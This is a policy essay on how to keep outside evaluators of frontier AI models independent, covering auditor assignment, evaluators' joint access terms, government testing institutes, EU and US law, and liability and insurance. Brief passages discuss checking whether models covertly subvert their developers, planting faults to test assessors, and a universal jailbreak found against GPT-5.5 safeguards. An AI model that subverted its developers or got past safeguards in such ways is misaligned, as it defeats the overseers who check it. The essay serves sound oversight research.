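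Such a law needs political support. 3ie attributes Gujarat's reform partly to court supervision, public activism and broad agreement, even among the plants and auditors, that the old system had failed. Frontier developers have not reached a similar agreement about AI audits. OpenAI opposes government-led oversight, and the Accord lets each company hire its own auditor.

### Few auditors and few developers

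Assigning auditors at random also requires enough of them to choose from. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms that did much the same work. Frontier AI evaluators specialise, so a fund that needs biological risks assessed can't send an expert on deceptive models. For some subjects it might have two or three candidates, and conflicts of interest could rule one of them out.

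Even a limited right to object would then give developers back much of their old power. OpenAI may already screen Transluce's staff, and any developer could reasonably ask to do the same with an assigned assessor. If there are three candidates and a developer can reject one, a strict assessor loses a one-in-three chance of each of that developer's audits, compared with a one-in-42 chance if there are 42 candidates. Developers should therefore have to give reasons for an objection, and someone else should decide whether those reasons are good enough.

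With so few assessors and developers, the same pairs would also soon be matched again. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as it would at a frontier developer. Longer assignments would reduce the training needed, and the developer couldn't end them early. But they would also give friendships time to form, so the fund would have to choose between an assessor who knows the developer and one who is new to it.

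Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. An engineering college could measure the same pollutants in the same place with the same equipment, and a large difference from the auditor's readings suggested that somebody had cheated. A second AI evaluator can rerun a fixed test on a saved version of a model, but much of the important work requires judgement, such as deciding whether a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Two honest evaluators may disagree about that, or one may find a fault the other lacked the skill to find, so paying for agreement could penalise the better evaluator.

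Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from the economist David Rahman that might suit AI better, which is to secretly change something and see whether the monitor reports it. An assessor could receive several models, one of which has a planted fault. This would test skill as well as honesty, without needing a second opinion. But usually only the developer can modify its models, so it would have to help plant the fault without warning the assessor.

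The experiment also depended on a regulator that acted on bad reports. The Belfer Center researchers found that frontier developers seldom respond publicly to serious outside findings, so more honest auditors might produce more accurate reports without making models much safer. India's national audit rules of August 2025 adopt random selection but weaken the assigned auditor in another way. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report normally prevails, and the rules don't require anyone to publish the audit. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that this could undermine the auditors' credibility.

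Neither assignment nor pooled payment gives an auditor access. In Gujarat, failing to file an audit was a legal offence with severe penalties, but about 30% of the plants in the study still didn't file in a given year. If auditors had no legal right of access, a frontier developer could accept an assigned auditor and then show it very little. METR already takes no fees from Anthropic, so a pool wouldn't reduce its main dependence, which is on access. Even if a fund had chosen Apollo Research and paid for all its work at OpenAI, Apollo and OpenAI would still have had to agree on how many training records Apollo could see.

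## Minimum terms agreed among evaluators

Apollo Research bargained alone over what it could see at OpenAI, and OpenAI had three other assessors to turn to if the talks failed. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all insisted on the same minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, has begun to write such terms.

The Forum issued its standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. METR used it for the *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce and SecureBio were also early adopters.

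An open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), followed on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. More than 100 people signed it at first, and later more than 200. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff from Transluce, METR, SecureBio and FAR.AI. They asked every frontier developer to accept five conditions:

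1. Developers don't own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or give it any payment or reward that depends on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest.
2. Each developer hosts several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and speak to the board without a filter. Developers can redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and the process has a time limit.
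4. Developers don't retaliate against unflattering conclusions, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators can count on funding after such a report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff.

These conditions allow a flat fee. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally charges a market rate, but accepts neither pay that depends on the outcome nor separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It is unclear how the rule on grants and investments applies to Apollo's grant from the AI Safety Fund, which several Apollo clients helped finance.

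The ban on rewards that depend on findings could also cover future access, which may be the reward evaluators value most. But nobody could prove that a developer would have invited an evaluator back after a more favorable report.

### Gaps in AEF-1

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 misses conflicts of interest that scientific journals routinely ask about. One checklist question is whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR still answered no. Bak-Coleman relies on METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have revealed more than the question required.

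The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Excluding everyone with such a tie would rule out much of a field of a few hundred people, many of whom have moved between developers and evaluators. Disclosing the ties would exclude nobody. An evaluator in job talks with a developer could work on something else.

Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so, though the evaluator must disclose any shares a rival holds. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Even so, a rival's stake could make an evaluator too harsh, or give OpenAI a respectable reason to limit the evaluator's access. American cardiology associations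 handle a similar problem by letting experts with ties to the maker of a competing product discuss treatment guidelines but not vote on the relevant recommendations.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with how the prospect of future access influences current evaluations. A disclosure form can do little about this, because every evaluator who hopes for another engagement has the same conflict.

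### Why a common minimum would help

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a credible evaluation is worth 100 to a developer. Granting the access in the letter would reduce that value by 60, through staff time and risk to the developer's secrets, while narrower access would reduce it by 20. If one credible evaluator accepts the narrower access, the developer hires it and gains 80 instead of 40. If they all refuse, the developer gains 40 by granting the full access and nothing otherwise, so it grants the full access.

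Each evaluator has little bargaining power alone because there are few developers to work for. The small number of developers also makes it easier to see which evaluator has broken an agreement, since developers usually announce the evaluators they host.

Agreement is also easier when there are few evaluators. If each evaluator has an independent 90% chance of keeping to the agreed terms, the chance that all of them do is 73% for three evaluators. It falls to 35% for ten and 1% for 42, the number of audit firms in the first year of the Gujarat experiment. Frontier evaluators specialise, so on some subjects only two or three would have to agree.

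The letter came at a good time for evaluators to bargain. Leaders of five AI companies had just called for embedded evaluators, while Apollo, METR and Transluce had yet to announce embedded work at Anthropic or OpenAI. These evaluators could still refuse poor terms without wasting months of preparation. But the AI companies that buy audits can coordinate too. The Frontier Model Forum described its members' practices for outside assessment in August 2025, four months before AEF-1 appeared.

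A common minimum on access only partly protects evaluators from retaliation. It stops a developer from narrowing an evaluator's access in the next engagement, but the developer can still replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one and offer the same access. To prevent that, other evaluators would have to refuse to replace a colleague who lost a contract for reporting a fault, and the letter does not commit them to do so.

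A minimum on access alone is therefore unlikely to reduce the chance of losing a client to 7.5%, the most that an auditor with four clients could tolerate in the model of an auditor's choice.

### How an agreement can fail

A developer can hire a firm outside the agreement. In the example above, the developer gains 40 by accepting the evaluators' terms, but it would gain more by giving narrow access to a less respected firm if that firm's report were worth more than 60 to it. The White House Accord makes this easier because it sets no minimum for access.

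Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day the letter appeared. Accenture does not meet the letter's condition on other business, because it has a joint product with Anthropic and offers services based on Claude. But Anthropic later gave METR much better access than most evaluators get, so it did not use Accenture to avoid a stricter evaluator altogether.

Evaluators can make firms outside the agreement less attractive by publishing the terms of every evaluation, so that customers and officials can give less weight to reports based on poor access. If this reduced the value of the outside firm's report from 70 to 50, the developer would accept the common terms. AEF-1's checklist could help, but only if the people who rely on these reports read the checklist.

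A member can also accept weaker terms to keep its access. Suppose five evaluators hold out for full access, worth 100 to each, while narrower access is worth 50. If the developer agrees but hosts only one of them, each has a one-in-five chance of a place, worth 20 on average. A member that accepts narrower access instead gets 50 for certain. If the developer would host three, holding out is worth 60 to each and becomes the better choice. The letter's request that developers host several evaluators would therefore help the evaluators hold to their shared terms.

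Three of Transluce's leaders had signed the letter, but two months later, in November, Transluce accepted less access than the letter demands, and so did Apollo. Both may have reasonably judged that limited access was better than none. But if OpenAI expected evaluators to think this way, it had little reason to offer more.

It is unclear whether any member of the Forum has turned down work over the terms. Failed negotiations rarely become public, and an evaluator that hopes to try again has a reason to keep quiet. The Forum could collect reports of refusals from its members and publish a yearly total, without naming the developers, to show whether developers ever lose an evaluator over the minimum terms.

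Competition law could also limit joint refusals. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people at public expense in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees, and in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal. The Court had also struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding in 1978, rejecting the argument that price competition would endanger public safety.

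Evaluators who demanded access and editorial control but made no demands about fees would have a better legal case, though a concern for safety might not be enough to protect them. Publishing a standard that each evaluator may adopt or ignore is legally safer than promising a boycott. AEF-1 works roughly this way, and the letter's signatories signed only in a personal capacity. But a voluntary agreement is also the easiest to abandon when a developer offers an evaluator a place.

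### What evaluators obtained in 2026

The table compares the letter with the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in the following two months.

| Condition | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay does not depend on findings | Met; unpaid | Required by Apollo's own rules | Met; takes no fees |
| Editorial control | Met, subject to redactions | Met, subject to redactions | Met, subject to redactions |
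| Openness about the limits of the work | Met | Met | Largely met |
| Redactions only for the listed reasons | Not met; can cover other non-public information | Not met; can cover other confidential information | Nearly met in the October terms |
| Access like a senior risk employee's | Not met | Not met | Largely met |
| Protection from retaliation | Future access not guaranteed | Future access not guaranteed | Anthropic can end or narrow access |

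METR's October terms match the letter most closely. They also allow redaction of legally privileged communications, which is not among the letter's reasons for redaction but which any company's lawyers would probably insist on. METR's November reports were still subject to broader redaction rights.

The letter may have had little to do with METR's better terms, because Amodei had offered comparable access six days before the letter appeared. OpenAI had made a similar promise but gave its assessors less access. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed.

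Both developers most readily accepted the terms that disadvantaged them least. An evaluator's right to choose its own words and describe its limits reveals no trade secrets, but access to records and the right to publish them might. Evaluators can probably secure the first two terms with little more than public pressure, but they will need a credible threat to refuse work to secure the other two.

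Both companies met the request to host several evaluators, at least in number. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further than the letter on timing by recommending continuous assessments that lead to detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo's two reports in four months would match that pace, but its pilot and Transluce's six-week pilot both have end dates. Anthropic has at least promised evaluators ongoing access.

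### Turning access into evidence

Full access would not guarantee a useful report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this objection in its title. An evaluator could have a company laptop, read every message and still produce no evidence for or against a safety claim. The letter mainly covers the relationship between evaluator and developer and leaves the method to the evaluator.

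Apollo Research addressed this problem in its September principles, which cover the risk that models covertly subvert their developers. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. The November pilot tests four such claims, so Apollo got the method it wanted but may not have the access to carry it out.

Even a clear claim can be hard to confirm. One of the four claims is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single clear attempt would disprove. But suppose a model tries once in every 100,000 sessions, and Apollo can read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and would recognise any attempt. Apollo would still have a 90% chance of finding nothing. It would need to read about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. A report that Apollo found no subversion would therefore mean little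 unless it also said how many sessions Apollo read and how it chose them.

Apollo's approach partly answers Cotra's objection that companies don't make standard claims, because the developer has to commit to one. It can't settle how to measure loss of control. But minimum terms could require the developer and evaluator to publish, before the work starts, what evidence would count against each claim. A developer that later withheld that evidence would find it harder to present the result as a success.

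None of the letter's five conditions requires a developer to act on a finding or even reply to it. The Belfer Center researchers found that developers seldom reply in public. Evaluators could add a condition that the developer publish a response to each serious finding within, say, 60 days. This would burden a developer much less than opening its training records, so evaluators might get it without a boycott.

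## Government evaluators and legal rights of access

An evaluator that objects to a developer's terms can only refuse the work. A government can fund evaluators from taxes, so that they don't need developers' fees, and can legally require developers to give them access. Britain and the United States have so far combined public funding with voluntary access. Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to demand access and fine developers that refuse.

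### Public money and voluntary access

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science department. It receives £66 million a year in taxpayer funding but can get the models only from developers. It works with them by agreement, and lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind among its featured work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. They also point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it this power would require legislation.

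The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is in the same position but has much less money. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test major new models before and after release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Trump administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

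Like Transluce in its work with OpenAI, a publicly funded institute has no fee at stake but still needs access to the developer's models. If it can't get access to the next one, it will struggle to recruit researchers or justify its budget. Developers want government contracts and goodwill, so they may be slower to punish a public institute than a non-profit for a critical report.

### Access that came late or not at all

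In April 2026 the British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against the use of GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for requests in general. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. Even if the institute had tested the fix and found it inadequate, OpenAI would still have been free to release the model.

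The British institute next lost access because of the American government. In the spring, Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to American organisations and the institute. By September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official explained that the administration wanted to secure American systems first, and that "they're American companies".

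Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The reversal came too late for pre-release testing of models already on sale.

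The episode matters because a third party interrupted the institute's access, and neither the institute nor the developers could easily overrule it. Nothing suggests that either developer was punishing the institute for a harsh report. The White House was already dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's July report, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

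In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in British AI policy. It warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Ministers had already announced plans to change the law on AI security, as Muncaster reported in October in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

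A right of access would have helped with GPT-5.5 only if it had covered the final safeguards and allowed time to test them. It might not have helped at all in September. The committee notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside Britain's reach. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if the US government told a developer not to grant access, the developer might delay its British launch.

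### The European power to demand access

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer is obeying the Act. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

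The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It must give reasons for the demand and set a deadline. A developer that fails to provide access, intentionally or through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, which might cost more than the fine.

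Developers' duties under this part of the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers and the fines took effect a year later. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

These powers combine the two counterweights that worked best together in the model, since someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator and the law provides the access. The developer therefore has little to withhold during that evaluation. But the evaluator may want to return to ordinary work soon afterwards, which would require voluntary access from the same developer.

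The Commission could avoid this by appointing only people who do no other work with developers, and the Act requires the experts to be independent of AI providers. But the field has only a few hundred specialists, and a strict reading of this requirement would exclude many of those who know the models best. METR has staff inside Anthropic but takes no fees from it, so it might still qualify.

The Act has other limits. It is written for models on the European market and is less clear about models that developers use only internally, where Apollo Research expects some of the worst risks to arise. It also provides for investigations, not routine audits of every model. And if the White House asked developers to withhold a model from the Commission, as it did with Britain, they would have to choose between a European fine and displeasing their own government.

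### When no qualified evaluator can be found

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers routine outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security.

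The code does not require a signatory to use an external evaluator for a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one already assessed. It also excuses a signatory that searches early, for instance through a public call open for at least 20 working days, but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The signatory must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

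A shortage of evaluators could make the second exception the norm. In a hypothetical market, six developers each release four models a year, and each model needs tests for four risks, for a total of 96 evaluations. If each risk has three qualified evaluators who can each do four evaluations a year, they can complete 48. Half the required evaluations would not be done, even if every developer had searched for evaluators in good faith.

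A developer could also search for an evaluator half-heartedly. If it offers low pay, a few days of testing and narrow access, good evaluators may decline, leaving it without one. Evaluators who jointly refuse bad terms in the hope of winning better ones could therefore release the developer from its duty, much as the rating agencies' refusal in July 2010 released issuers from a disclosure rule.

The AI Office could close part of this gap by counting a search for evaluators as genuine only if the offer made to them met published minimum terms on access, time and pay. The code already bars signatories from legal or technical retaliation against outside evaluators who test released models and follow certain rules. But if a developer didn't invite an evaluator back, it would be hard to show that the decision was retaliation.

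### Disclosure and audit in American law

Most American rules on frontier AI require developers to disclose information but do not require them to give auditors access. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and describe how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework, and it requires incident reports within 72 hours.

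Disclosure still lets customers and journalists compare developers, and it gives those that have promised outside testing a reason to arrange it. But it doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict evaluator.

Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028, whereas California's verifier scheme is optional and Connecticut's is a pilot. Transformer reported in April that AVERI, a research group on AI audits, had endorsed an Illinois bill for verifying whether companies follow their own safety policies. The bill goes further than California's law, which requires companies to publish such policies but gives outsiders few ways to check whether companies follow them.

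No federal law requires an outside audit. In August the administration finalized the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official who announced this to Reuters did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

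Outsiders can't tell what it means to pass a secret test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI output based entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". In October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, but the task force has no statutory authority to enforce this.

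| Rule or programme | What it asks of a developer | Can the developer keep outsiders out? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Access for the Commission's evaluators on demand | Not without risking a fine |
| EU code of practice | External evaluators for each systemic risk | Yes, by not signing or by using an exception |
| Illinois, from 2028 | An independent audit every year | No |
| California | A published framework, incident reports and an account of outsiders' role | Yes |
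| New York, from 2027 | A published framework and incident reports | Yes |
| US federal tests | Voluntary tests of hacking ability | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary testing before release | Yes |

Congress could add to these duties, as the FRONTIER AI Act would, or remove them. In April, Representative Jay Obernolte was close to releasing a bill that would override state AI laws. Representative Sam Liccardo declined to co-sponsor it because it lacked requirements he considered critical for safety. Such a law could cancel the Illinois audit before it starts.

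Compulsory audits work much better when the auditor also has a legal right of access. In the model's base case, compulsory audits alone are enough only if they cut the auditor's chance of losing the client after reporting a fault to 7.5%. If the law also guarantees access, a 15% chance is low enough.

### Public inspectors in other industries

Governments inspect some dangerous industries themselves and leave others to private auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine high-risk fields, nearly all in the United States, including civil aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, radio devices and company accounts. They scored each field on features such as how severe and uncertain its risks were, how hard safety was to verify and how sensitive the information was.

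Public bodies did more of the auditing in fields where these scores were high and a few companies dominated the market. Government inspectors are heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private firms do most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, which are too numerous for officials to check one by one.

Stein and colleagues conclude from this pattern that public bodies should take a direct part in deep tests of AI models for critical risks, especially tests that use sensitive information. Private auditors under public oversight could examine companies' governance and security and run standard tests from outside. Anthropic has done nearly the opposite by giving METR, a private body, access close to that of its own risk teams.

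The study supports this division of labour only indirectly. It recorded who did the auditing but not how many faults they found, and it assumed that an arrangement works well when it suits the industry's risks. Its nine cases are also too few to separate the effect of danger from the effects of politics and history.

Governments have an advantage in this market. The small number of developers makes a private auditor dangerously dependent on each one, but it also keeps the number of audits low enough for a public body to handle. An agency that gets its funding and access by law can stay honest without having 11 clients.

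A government evaluator needs many skilled people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing advanced AI in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen gathering evidence on a single threat. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The American centre's $10 million would pay for 40 people at an assumed $250,000 each, enough for three teams of 12 and four managers.

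Governments have trouble recruiting evaluators because they usually pay less than developers and hire more slowly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the British institute has recruited top technical people despite its lower salaries, so the problem can be solved. OpenAI's argument that governments lack the expertise to evaluate frontier models is therefore weaker for Britain than for the United States. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is compatible with its opposition to government-led oversight, because a better-funded centre still could not stop a launch.

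### Political pressure and delay

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments' "technical expertise, capacity, and agility". A public institute also depends on a single government, which provides close to 100% of its money, the usual measure of a client's importance. A government that wants its AI companies to succeed may not welcome a report that one of their models is dangerous.

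In April the Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director of the American centre within days of appointing him. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

ABC News reports that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, under the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross's office reportedly asked developers to withhold their models from Britain.

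Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more attention and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders cannot tell while the centre publishes nothing.

Government reviews can also delay useful work, including other governments' reviews. Three 30-day reviews take 90 days if each government insists on waiting for the previous review to finish, but 30 days if they run at the same time. A developer facing a three-month wait would have a strong commercial reason to skip any voluntary review.

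A government could give its institute more independence with a budget fixed for several years, a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss and a legal duty to publish findings by a set date. It could also ensure that an evaluator outside its control has access to the same models, because a finding is harder to suppress when someone else may report it. The British institute can be that evaluator for American models, but the White House prevented this for 17 days in the autumn.

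## Proposals to make auditors or insurers pay for missed dangers

An outside auditor who passes a dangerous AI model probably owes nothing to the people the model later harms. Lawmakers could make the auditor liable, require developers to buy insurance and let the insurer hire the auditor, or license private auditors and withhold their pay when they miss a danger. All these measures would make a careless or dishonest report more expensive, but they differ in who would pay.

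### What an auditor owes to strangers

American law on auditors' liability to people who aren't their clients goes back to *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was insolvent. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the balance sheet, lent the importer money and lost it. The court held that the accountants owed no duty of care to a lender who wasn't their client. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless mistake could otherwise expose them to claims of unlimited size from an unlimited number of people. Ultramares could still sue them for fraud.

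Many states have since extended the duty to a limited group of people who the accountant knows will rely on the report. That does little to help someone harmed by an AI model, who has probably never heard of the audit. Courts have been more generous to people with physical injuries. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the shoes carried the magazine's seal of approval. The victim of an AI accident could try a similar argument.

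A contract can also limit what an auditor owes its client. Evaluators' contracts are mostly confidential, but OpenAI's standard terms for business customers cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Under a similar clause, an unpaid evaluator like Transluce would owe the developer nothing. The clause wouldn't bind an injured third party, who never signed the contract.

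The best-known lawsuits over AI are against developers and the businesses that use their models, and no court appears to have decided what an evaluator owes victims. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls the division of liability between evaluator, developer and user "almost entirely unresolved". Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private auditors, also sponsored the CSIS study.

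### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

French courts have held a certifier liable to people it had no contract with. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. About 300,000 women received them, according to DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017). TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's procedures, which allowed PIP to sell the implants in Europe. The fraud came to light in March 2010, and PIP later went out of business, so the certifier was an obvious company to sue.

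In 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault by the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Two years later, the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers have no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, a point that TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasises. But in February 2021 the Aix court held TÜV liable in a different set of claims. According to a notice from the Aix-en-Provence Court of Appeal (2021), this was the first such finding by an appeal court. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported an award of €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case with more than 13,000 women, or about €39 million in all.

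PIP's paperwork showed that it had bought too little of the authorised gel for the number of implants it was making. According to one ruling of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, the accounts open to TÜV's auditors showed no purchases of the gel in 2004. A companion ruling (Cour de cassation, 2023) refers to a finding that the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy during a visit in November 2004.

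In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The court also overturned parts of the earlier judgments and sent the case to the appeal court in Lyon. TÜV points out that PIP deceived it too, and the criminal courts agreed. But the medical journal Prescrire notes that the civil court described a close relationship between PIP and TÜV's French subsidiary, which had combined auditing with managing payments for certification.

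The PIP case shows that an auditor can owe a duty to third parties without facing the unlimited claims that Cardozo feared. But the ruling came in 2023, 13 years after the fraud was discovered. A manager deciding in 2004 whether to ask PIP awkward questions would hardly have worried about a judgment 19 years later.

The French approach could also give AI auditors a reason to avoid evidence. TÜV was at fault largely because it could have seen the warning signs in PIP's accounts. If courts judged an AI auditor only by the records it had, the auditor would face less risk of liability without a developer's training logs. A law could prevent this by listing the records that every auditor must request and treating a failure to request them as negligence.

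### Small auditors and large damages

The 2021 award was worth about $47 million, two-thirds of the commitments METR raised in the six months to August 2026. A popular AI model has far more users than PIP had customers, so a claim against METR could be much larger. But an auditor can't lose more than it has, and a claim for $100 million would bankrupt METR just as a claim for $10 billion would. The larger claim would therefore give it no more reason to be careful.

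Accenture could pay much more in damages than a specialist that only does evaluations. Unlimited liability would therefore favour big consultancies, which often have other business with developers. It could also reduce the number of auditors. The rating agencies refused to accept new liability in 2010, and Fathom's article warns that open-ended liability already discourages evaluators from entering the field.

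*A proposed corporate governance reform* (Ronen, 2006) raises another objection to relying on liability, drawn from the auditing of company accounts. A client that gains a lot from a false report can pay its auditor enough to cover the legal risk, so the threat of damages may raise the price of a dishonest audit without preventing it.

A cap on damages would answer some of these objections. Suppose an auditor has four clients, and each client's future fees are worth $2 million to it and access to each is worth another $2 million. The auditor would need to face damages of about $17 million before honesty became the more profitable choice. A cap of $20 million would be high enough, and METR could survive paying it. But honest auditors miss things too. If a careful auditor had a 5% chance of losing such a case, each audit would have an expected cost of $1 million, and the auditor would have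 to charge more or find a donor to cover it.

Insuring the auditors would spread that cost. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, proposes that AI auditors carry professional indemnity cover once insurers can supply it. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, told Fathom that the field needs specialist policies. But if the insurer pays the whole claim, the auditor loses little by being careless. Insurers should therefore require the auditor to pay part of each claim, and should charge higher premiums to firms with bad records.

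### Letting the insurer hire the auditor

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, proposes making developers buy liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay for harm the developer is liable for, so it would want to know how dangerous a model is before setting the premium. An insurer that relied on a lenient auditor would charge too little and lose money.

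Insurers may also take more of the possible harm into account than their customers do. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but ignores that benefit when deciding how much to spend. An insurer that covers the whole street saves on claims from the neighbouring houses too, so it has more reason to insist on the work.

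Ronen had proposed a similar system for company accounts. Instead of hiring an auditor, a company would buy insurance that pays investors if its accounts turn out to be false. The insurer would appoint and pay the auditor, and would withdraw or renegotiate the cover if the auditor found serious problems. To claim, investors wouldn't have to prove that anyone had lied. The company would publish the amount of cover and the premium, so low cover or a high premium would be a sign to investors that its accounts were doubtful.

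The auditor would still depend on a client, but that client would be the insurer, which loses money when an audit misses something. Ronen expects each insurer to give an auditor work at several companies, so the auditor could lose many jobs after one bad failure. A company could choose from the insurer's list of approved auditors, which would help it find one that understands its business. For frontier AI, the list would be so short that the developer could have nearly as much choice as it has now.

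Compulsory insurance could also help auditors get access, because an insurer could threaten a developer in a way that METR can't. The insurer could refuse cover until the developer showed its auditor the training records, and a developer that couldn't release a model without cover would have to agree or find another insurer.

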